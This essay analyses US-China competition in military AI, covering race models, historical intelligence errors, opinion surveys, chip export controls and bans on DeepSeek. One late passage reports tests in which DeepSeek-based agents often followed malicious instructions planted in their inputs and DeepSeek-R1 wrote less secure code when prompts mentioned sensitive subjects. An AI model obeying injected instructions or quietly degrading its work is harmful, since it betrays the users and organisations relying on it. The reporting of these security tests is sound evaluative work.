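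Jervis also distinguished two ways a confrontation can go wrong. In a spiral, both states mainly want security but mistake each other's precautions for aggression. Firmness then makes matters worse because it confirms the other side's fears. Some historians explain the outbreak of the First World War this way. In the second, deterrence fails because a state that does want to expand takes its opponent's restraint for weakness. The usual example is Britain and France giving way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

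A government that misjudges a rival's motives will choose the wrong response. If China is arming mainly because it fears the United States, an American build-up gives it more reason to arm, while limits that both sides could verify might ease that fear. If Beijing intends to seize Taiwan as soon as it thinks it can win, American restraint might lead it to attack sooner.

Most of the public evidence on China's military AI doesn't show whether China is motivated by fear or by expansionist aims. Either motive would lead the PLA to ask companies for drone swarms and decision support systems, so more purchase notices would show more of what it wants but hardly anything about why. Even the radar-jamming software with targets in Taiwan is only a hint of expansionist aims, since armed forces prepare for wars that their governments may never start. Beijing's response to an offer of mutual limits would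 be more informative, especially if the offer required China to give something up.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger m is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on taking fewer precautions.

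A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. They will settle at a Nash equilibrium, a safety level s at which neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by m. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where s is the probability that the AI works and e is the added value of being the team that built it. Lowering s also makes the team's AI slightly more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time. The two effects balance when s × e / m = 1/2, so equilibrium safety is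 m/(2e), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

With m = 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, although both could have had 0.5 by staying safe. Without an agreement they won't both stay safe, because each would gain by cutting safety. Adding teams makes the problem worse, and with five teams and e = 1, safety falls to 0.2.

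Warnings about China could have a similar effect by raising enmity. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be that bad has reason to accept a great deal of risk to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

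### When information makes a race more dangerous

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more can increase the risk of disaster. The table gives this risk for two teams with m = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
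| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. Taking them brings it closer to the stronger team, which then has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the leader and its closest rival. The leader lowers its safety level, s, until the rival no longer finds overtaking worth the danger, which happens when s equals the gap divided by e. If e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 when the gap is 0.6, and 0.1 when the gap is 0.1.

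Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is correct. But under the same formula, a leader that was 0.6 ahead and believed it was only 0.1 ahead would run a 90 per cent risk of disaster instead of 40 per cent. Exaggerating how close China is could therefore be dangerous even if it made nobody dislike China more.

Information can also make a race safer. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rival developers can keep to a slower pace, but each can secretly speed up for a while before the others notice. Racing is always a possible outcome. However, a developer gains less from cheating if the others will soon find out and start racing too, so making the capabilities of unreleased models public helps to sustain the slower pace. In the 2013 model, the teams choose only once and have no agreement to protect, so openness can't help them in this way.

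*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn an average of 59 each. An unsafe developer can earn about 122 against a safe one, but risks losing everything. If that risk is below about 52 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe, and if it is above 92 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those figures either outcome is stable, so each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Claims about a rival's intentions would have the most influence in this range.

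Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertain information, differences in enmity and changes over time. They also assume a single winner, which is a bigger problem for applying the model to China. That assumption might suit a race to build the first superintelligence, but the second army to get good translation software still benefits from it. The teams in the model also can't copy each other. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI showed competitors that reasoning models worked when it released its first one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If a leader's progress helps its rival catch up, racing gains less time than the model implies.

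### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. The Soviets had tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The forecasts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by two former CIA analysts, Bird and Bird.

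| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 |
| Late 1957 | US Air Force | 500 in 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| 1960 | US Army and Navy | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | US Air Force | About 200 by mid-1961 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) shows that American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of current Soviet strength that month to between 10 and 25 launchers. They were still estimating, but they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put missiles. The United States had an operational ICBM from September 1959 and was never behind in the number deployed.

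Soviet secrecy and boasting were partly to blame for the overestimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that "Americans believed in our power". The forecasts also followed each service's interests. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force and gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But even the lowest were too high, so self-interest can't explain the whole error.

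Another cause was that people confused what the Soviets could build with what they would build. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, and politicians and journalists compared these with what the United States planned to build. Statements that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to use commercial AI can lead readers to make the same mistake.

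The head of Air Force intelligence still disagreed with the lower estimate in September 1961. He thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers, partly because their missile had tested well and had been ready for over 18 months. He also argued that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". The other agencies thought the missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Moscow was waiting for a better one. The Air Force inferred deployment from a successful test, and capability from hostile intentions. People reason similarly when they treat a televised swarm test or a speech by Xi as evidence that the PLA has a working system.

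The Soviet threat was real. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of targets in Europe. Analysts had been roughly right about these missiles, though they had badly misjudged the ones Americans feared most.

It is harder to say how much the false gap added to the arms race. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The CIA's 1968 paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* conceded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, but argued that their estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it. The CIA had an interest in saying so, though Sputnik would have alarmed Americans whatever the agencies had forecast.

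Correcting the estimate did not end the competition. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his weakness in ICBMs. His successors built a force that overtook the American one around the end of the 1960s.

### A rival underestimated

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. Moscow then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western intelligence agencies suspected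 a violation but did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

American restraint had not led the Soviets to hold back, but fear also seems to have played a part. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and saw that they were not.

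Military AI is closer to the Soviet biological weapons programme than to the missile gap. Satellites eventually settled the argument about ICBMs because launch sites are large and hard to disguise. A targeting model can run in an ordinary data centre, just as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, so the lack of visible Chinese systems is not very reassuring. But the Soviet deception is not evidence about China, since Western governments learned the truth from a witness who knew the programme, not from a general suspicion of Moscow.

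### Do claims about China change public opinion?

Claims about a rival could feed competition by winning votes for military spending or against regulation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the most direct test, a 2018 survey experiment on 2,000 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or, in the control group, none. In the first article, a security official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. In the third, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all humanity.

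The official's argument hardly changed participants' views. Only Musk's message had a clear effect, a 27 per cent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. But the experiment was a poor test of the race story itself, because everyone, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. It could test only whether a further argument about China affected people who had just read that claim.

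Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reported a larger shift in a Gallup survey. Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons by 48 to 39 per cent, but when asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, they favoured doing so by 53 to 32 per cent. The question did not name China. Because it asked people to assume the foreign weapons existed, the result shows how Americans might respond to a proven threat, which could be very different from how they would respond to an official's claim about one.

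Support for regulation looks firmer. In another Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent put speed first. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress for regulating AI, and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Neither survey compared people who had heard about a Chinese threat with people who had not, so we can't tell from them whether such claims weaken support for rules.

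Attitudes to AI itself may matter more than attitudes to China. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Those who thought AI beneficial were much more likely to support its military use. To the researchers' surprise, so were those who saw greater risks in AI. These are correlations, but people who worry about AI may want their own country to have it because they expect others to use it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported that Americans more familiar with AI attached more importance to their country's leadership in it, even after adjusting for age, sex and education. Views also differ by party. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that being the leader in AI was important.

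Frightening people can also make cooperation seem more likely. In an informal experiment on LessWrong, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some participants first read a scenario in which advisers urged an immediate military strike against a possible existential threat. On average, they gave a 48 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, compared with 39 per cent in the control group. The combined result for four such questions was only just statistically significant, and participants were asked whether they expected agreements, not whether they wanted them. Still, the result is more consistent with the effect of Musk's warning than with the idea that fear always favours an arms build-up.

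Voters may be the wrong people to study, because a much smaller group of officials and legislators decides on military programmes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, on what she described as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark is only one observer's impression.

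### Does China react to American military AI?

Supporters of racing often argue that American restraint would achieve little because China would build the same systems whatever the United States did. They treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other chooses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing in part that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

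Chinese military writers pay attention to American programmes. In 2014 the Pentagon announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve its military advantage through new technology, including autonomous systems. In April 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early study of the PLA's writings on AI, described strategists who followed these initiatives closely and feared a widening gap. Maven's formal name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and "algorithmic warfare" later became a familiar term in PLA writing. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of having "provoked and intensified competition among major countries".

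This is good evidence that American programmes influenced Chinese thinking, but it doesn't show that they caused Chinese spending. An officer who wants money for AI has a reason to cite a rival's programme, as American officers do. The PLA might also copy an idea because it looks useful, without feeling threatened by it. Kania thought that the PLA was also strongly impressed by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and a change in Pentagon policy wouldn't have prevented that.

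The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gave Chinese writers a more vivid example. *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？*, an article on whether AI is changing war from the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻, called the campaign the first war in which large AI models were central to operational command. *Behind gunfire and bloodshed, how is the Middle East situation being turned* (China Military, 2026), a Global Times article carried on the PLA's English-language site, criticised AI-generated videos of the strikes that the White House had posted online. *8 takeaways from the US-Iran war* (Zhou, 2026) drew lessons about asymmetric warfare and the decline of American sea power and alliances.

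These articles show interest and disapproval, but they aren't evidence that the PLA changed its plans, and the Sichuan outlet probably exaggerated the novelty. *What is the Chinese military thinking about the Iran war?* (Singer, 2026) presents an invented memo from a senior PLA analyst. Singer, an American author, wrote it as an exercise, so quoting it as Chinese thinking would mistake an American's guess for the PLA's own view.

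Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects Chinese debates about safety. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a second-hand account of one person's view, but it fits the security dilemma's prediction that each side's hawks strengthen the other's.

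### What each military is known to have used

The Iran campaign also provides better evidence of American AI in combat than is available for the PLA. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concluded that AI had sped up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and warned that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Judging how well the systems worked would also require knowing how many of the recommended targets were wrong and how many of those errors analysts caught.

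Most public evidence about the PLA's AI does not show it in use, and China has fought no recent war in which it could have tried modern AI. So on the public record, the United States is ahead in using AI in war, and China is ahead in using it for domestic control.

Some American officials think China is much further along. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds told a defence forum in early December 2026 that China had created "their own version" of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to link sensors and weapons. He said that China had integrated AI into its version over the past year much faster than Americans could have imagined. Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees and may have seen classified evidence, but in the quoted remarks he did not explain what the AI does or how well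 it works. If he is right, China's network may also be an example of the PLA copying an American idea.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre of CNAS has long objected to the term "AI arms race". His *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019) argued that the idea was mistaken and created risks of its own. Political scientists usually reserve "arms race" for rivals that expand their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (CNAS, 2021) said that military AI did not meet this definition, and compared AI to electricity rather than to a missile or a tank. He later told Rodriguez, an interviewer, that AI accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and described an "adoption competition" over which military's culture could make best use of the technology.

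The budget figure depends on what counts as AI. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI grew quickly, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the 2024 amount was only about 0.2 per cent of its total request. There is no comparable figure for the PLA.

Scharre thinks the stakes of AI competition are serious even though it is not an arms race. Industrialisation was not an arms race either, yet by 1900 Europe had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing and China had 6 per cent, and European military power grew accordingly. He also worries that militaries will cut back on testing and field unsafe systems if they believe they are in a race.

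In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes a different claim, that the two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He calls the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Transformer, whose article draws on a paper he co-wrote. China's AI+ plan does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan only proposes to explore ways of developing it. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power for such a project, which would be harder to hide than a policy goal. This is a good case against the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI, but not against claims about military AI.

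Other analysts think the rivalry is real whatever people call it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, attributes the rivalry to the two countries' opposed preferences for the world order, and says Beijing uses all the tools of state power to favour its own companies. The Cipher Brief argues that a three-month lead in the best models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI to speed up military operations. This is close to the competition over adoption that Scharre describes, although he would draw calmer conclusions.

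The main disagreement is about whether a lead would last. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that ideas spread too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. They acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment, where factories and practical know-how matter more than published ideas. They also acknowledge that AI that improves itself might turn a small lead into a large one, but they expect shortages of hardware and energy to slow it down. If they are wrong about that, being first could matter a great deal, and evidence about what the PLA buys today can't settle the question.

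For military AI, "adoption competition" describes the public evidence better than "arms race". Both armed forces are trying to fit new software into old organisations, and each studies what the other does. The choice of term can affect how they treat testing. A commander who believes he is in a race will see six months of testing as a delay, but testing is part of adoption, because officers who have seen a system fail in an exercise are unlikely to trust it in a war.

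## Policies that have rested on the claims

Under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, American officials have cited China's military AI as a reason to restrict chip exports. Politicians and companies have since used similar claims to argue for removing Chinese models from American computers and for blocking state AI laws. For each policy, the table shows the furthest step that public evidence supports, out of the five from a stated aim to a system that works in use.

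| Policy | Claim behind it | Main public evidence | Furthest step for the PLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Advanced chips help modernise the PLA | Official plans and possible military uses | Stated aim |
| Licensed H200 sales, January 2026 | Safeguards can keep chips from military users | Exporters' certifications and laboratory tests | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Rented computing could support weapons and spying | Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres | Request |
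| DeepSeek removal order, July 2026 | DeepSeek endangers federal systems | An unpublished recommendation | Unknown |
| House proposals, November 2026 | Chinese models create dependence and security risks | Company records, model tests and PLA notices | Request |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | America is in a race for global dominance | Mostly assertion | Stated aim |

### Chip exports from 2022 to 2026

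On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and refusing them by default. The bureau said such chips could speed up military planning and help with jamming and signals intelligence. It cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and military-civil fusion, which are evidence of China's aims. Stronger evidence was available from CSET researchers, who in June 2022 had identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchasing records, nearly all of them American designs. PLA units were evidently buying American chips, though very few.

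The 2022 rule restricted fast chips only if they could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange to make the H800, which it could still sell to China, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. The bureau closed that loophole in November 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, then agreed in July to allow them again.

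On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved version of a chip that the 2022 rule had barred, and that the government would take a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security then adopted a policy of reviewing each application on its merits, set out in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). The bureau also requires buyers to be non-military and to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment.

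Laboratory tests can show what a chip does but not how the buyer will use it. Judging that depends on screening, which seems to have been poor in at least one case. The department approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese firm with an empty registered address, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary carried by ChinaTechNews.com. By the same account, the department cleared almost 900,000 advanced chips for shipment. Several of the buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of companies tied to the Chinese military. Being on the list doesn't prove that a company's chips serve the PLA, but it does mean the department approved sales to companies the Pentagon was warning about.

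Between 2022 and 2026, public evidence that the PLA wanted American chips grew, yet Washington allowed China to buy better ones. Officials never withdrew the claim that the PLA would benefit, but Trump gave more weight to other things, including jobs and revenue.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on a server in Malaysia, for example, and training a model over the internet. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau*, 2026), but a Chinese customer could still rent from a foreign owner.

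The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts remote access to advanced chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also began requiring licences for most advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The same rule formally repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. The bureau had justified that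 system, too, by citing circumvention by "countries of concern".

The bureau justifies the November rule by saying that rented chips can train models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities". This is a claim about what is possible, and the best-documented renters are commercial companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The PLA unit that tried to rent Nvidia computing time in July 2024 is more relevant, but its notice was only a request, and the supplier could have been inside China, where the new rule would not apply.

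Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. He had just resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, who runs Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that handled Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she was, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed's chips reached China. Some provisions had been widely expected, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

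The ChinaTechNews.com commentary's complaint that the rule covers the hardware but not renting it out is a little unfair, because the bureau does require a data centre to get a licence if it starts serving large Chinese customers after receiving the chips. But the bureau's main threat against existing data centres that ignore the rule is to cut off future chips, which won't deter an owner who already has enough. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let the government license remote access directly.

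### The same demand, opposite policies

McFaul and Bresnick of CSET argue that PLA requests for Nvidia chips are a reason to tighten export controls. If Chinese alternatives were just as good, PLA units would have little reason to request a product they may be unable to get. Each chip they fail to obtain should leave them with something slower or harder to use. If civilian companies help the PLA, selling chips to those companies also helps it.

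The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission draws the same conclusion. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls on Congress to require tracking technology in controlled chips and to make refusal of certain licences a firm policy rather than a presumption. It also recommends supervised cloud rental of some powerful chips instead of sales. A cloud provider can see who its customers are, report suspected military work and cut off access, none of which is possible once a chip is in a Chinese server room. The November rule is based on the same fear but restricts renting from foreign data centres. The two policies could be compatible if American companies rented out the chips under strict rules.

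Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion from Chinese demand. Its chips run on CUDA, software long used by developers around the world, and moving a large project to Huawei's software can take months. The company argues that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they will keep using American technology, and Huawei will have fewer customers to fund the development of better chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that Washington should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". American officials would also keep the power to cut China off.

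The argument about software is plausible. Huawei needs programmers as well as factories, and Huang said in October 2025 that the controls had reduced Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market from 95 per cent to zero. But China was subsidising its own chip industry years before 2022, and Beijing can order companies to buy Huawei chips even when Nvidia's are available. Dependence also lasts only as long as the buyer accepts it. Huang has said that the PLA can't rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. Chinese companies can see the same danger, so they have good reason to buy Nvidia's chips now and prepare to replace them.

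Nvidia also has an obvious interest. In the third quarter of 2026, it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips (the family that includes the H200) to China, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). In November the company said it was no longer shipping them.

Some supporters of tougher policies base their case on China's weakness. Mahmood told the House China committee in April 2026 that China's ambitions "outstrip its abilities", and that shortages of capital, talent and chips would push it to steal American AI. This is a coherent argument for better security, but if Chinese strength and Chinese weakness are both reasons for tougher measures, better evidence about China's capabilities will do little to settle how tough those measures should be.

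### Have the controls slowed the PLA?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI as a whole. The commission concluded in November 2026 that China's shortage of computing power was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls", as Stan reported. Chinese developers have said much the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to help Washington justify its policy. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

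But a national shortage may make little difference to a PLA laboratory. According to the ChinaTechNews.com commentary, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in May 2025 would have needed about one in every 41,000 of those. Even if the controls made the chips expensive and hard to maintain, a determined military customer could probably find sixteen. It would have much more trouble getting the thousands needed to train a leading model from scratch, or to run one for a large part of the force.

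The controls could also slow the PLA indirectly by delaying DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies whose models its units download. The effect may be small in cyber operations, where the best Chinese models seem to be less than six months behind American ones. But nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and Chinese companies may have made up for some of the chips they lack by copying American models.

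Purchasing records could provide a better test. If PLA tenders for Nvidia chips failed much more often than similar tenders for Huawei servers, or if units repeatedly gave up and bought something slower, the controls would be having a direct effect. Researchers would need to match each tender with its outcome, which CSET's studies did not do. Public evidence supports the claim that the controls have reduced China's computing power, but it does not show that they delayed any particular PLA system or made it work less well.

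### Chinese models in American systems

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but does not apply to national security systems, private businesses or individuals. The department said it had reviewed a recommendation from a federal purchasing council and "affiliated evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the department was worried about data leaks, hidden behaviour in the model or help for the PLA.

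Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, welcomed the DHS ban on DeepSeek in federal IT systems. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he called DeepSeek a tool for the Party to "spy, steal, and subvert export controls". His No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all models from countries the United States treats as adversaries.

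The joint House report of 20 November 2026 goes further. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley. The committees also want an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. A company could then find out whether its customer service software contained a Chinese model under another name.

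The committees base much of their case on Huawei. Congress's intelligence committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Committee on Homeland Security argues that a Chinese model could be harder to remove, because anyone can download, adapt and rename it. This is a good argument for keeping records but a weaker one for a ban, because a company that has the weights can keep running the model even if the developer stops cooperating, whereas a carrier still needs Huawei for parts and updates.

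PLA requests for DeepSeek add little to this case. An American delivery company that runs the model on its own servers does not send its customers' data to the PLA, and the PLA can download the model whether or not Americans use it. The model's behavior matters more. In September 2025 CAISI reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Two months later the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of training. These are real security problems, and other researchers can repeat the tests, but the tests covered models from 2025 and do not prove sabotage.

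Critics of a broad ban also point to the cost. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they make AI cheaper in many industries. The House committees partly agree, having found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance, and they want to build one. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

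There are similar disagreements about broader measures against Chinese companies and researchers. At a House hearing on economic espionage in June 2026, witnesses said that the Chinese military was the first to benefit from stolen technology. John Yang, who heads a civil rights group, agreed with other critics that theft needed a response but asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). A targeted policy on Chinese AI models might ban them from power station controls but only require disclosure when they are used for restaurant bookings.

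South Korea's government acted earlier and on narrower grounds. In February 2025 it restricted DeepSeek on government computers because of how much data the service collected and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). That April, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of the Chinese company ByteDance without their consent. Because the finding was about a service in ordinary use, it gave the government a better reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's app than a PLA purchase notice would have. It would not justify banning a copy of the model that ran entirely on South Korean servers.

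### China as an argument against regulation

In March 2025 AI companies sent the White House suggestions for its planned AI Action Plan, and several cited China in support. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and compared it to Huawei, more than a year before the House committees made a similar comparison. OpenAI also asked for federal protection from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted work, warning that the race would be "effectively over" if only Chinese developers had free access to such data. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules, and it criticised Biden's chip export system for burdening American cloud companies. Anthropic cited the rivalry with China in asking for stronger chip controls and government testing of powerful models.

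The companies may well have believed what they wrote about China. But a developer facing copyright lawsuits and dozens of state laws would want relief from both even if China had no AI industry. And because Anthropic does not sell chips, tighter controls on them would cost it little.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, tightening enforcement of chip export controls, and having government researchers study Chinese models. Rivalry with China thus became a reason both to reduce domestic regulation and to enforce export controls more strictly. These policies are consistent if domestic rules slow American companies and export rules slow Chinese ones, but each effect needs its own evidence.

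Earlier that month the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump returned to the idea in November, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

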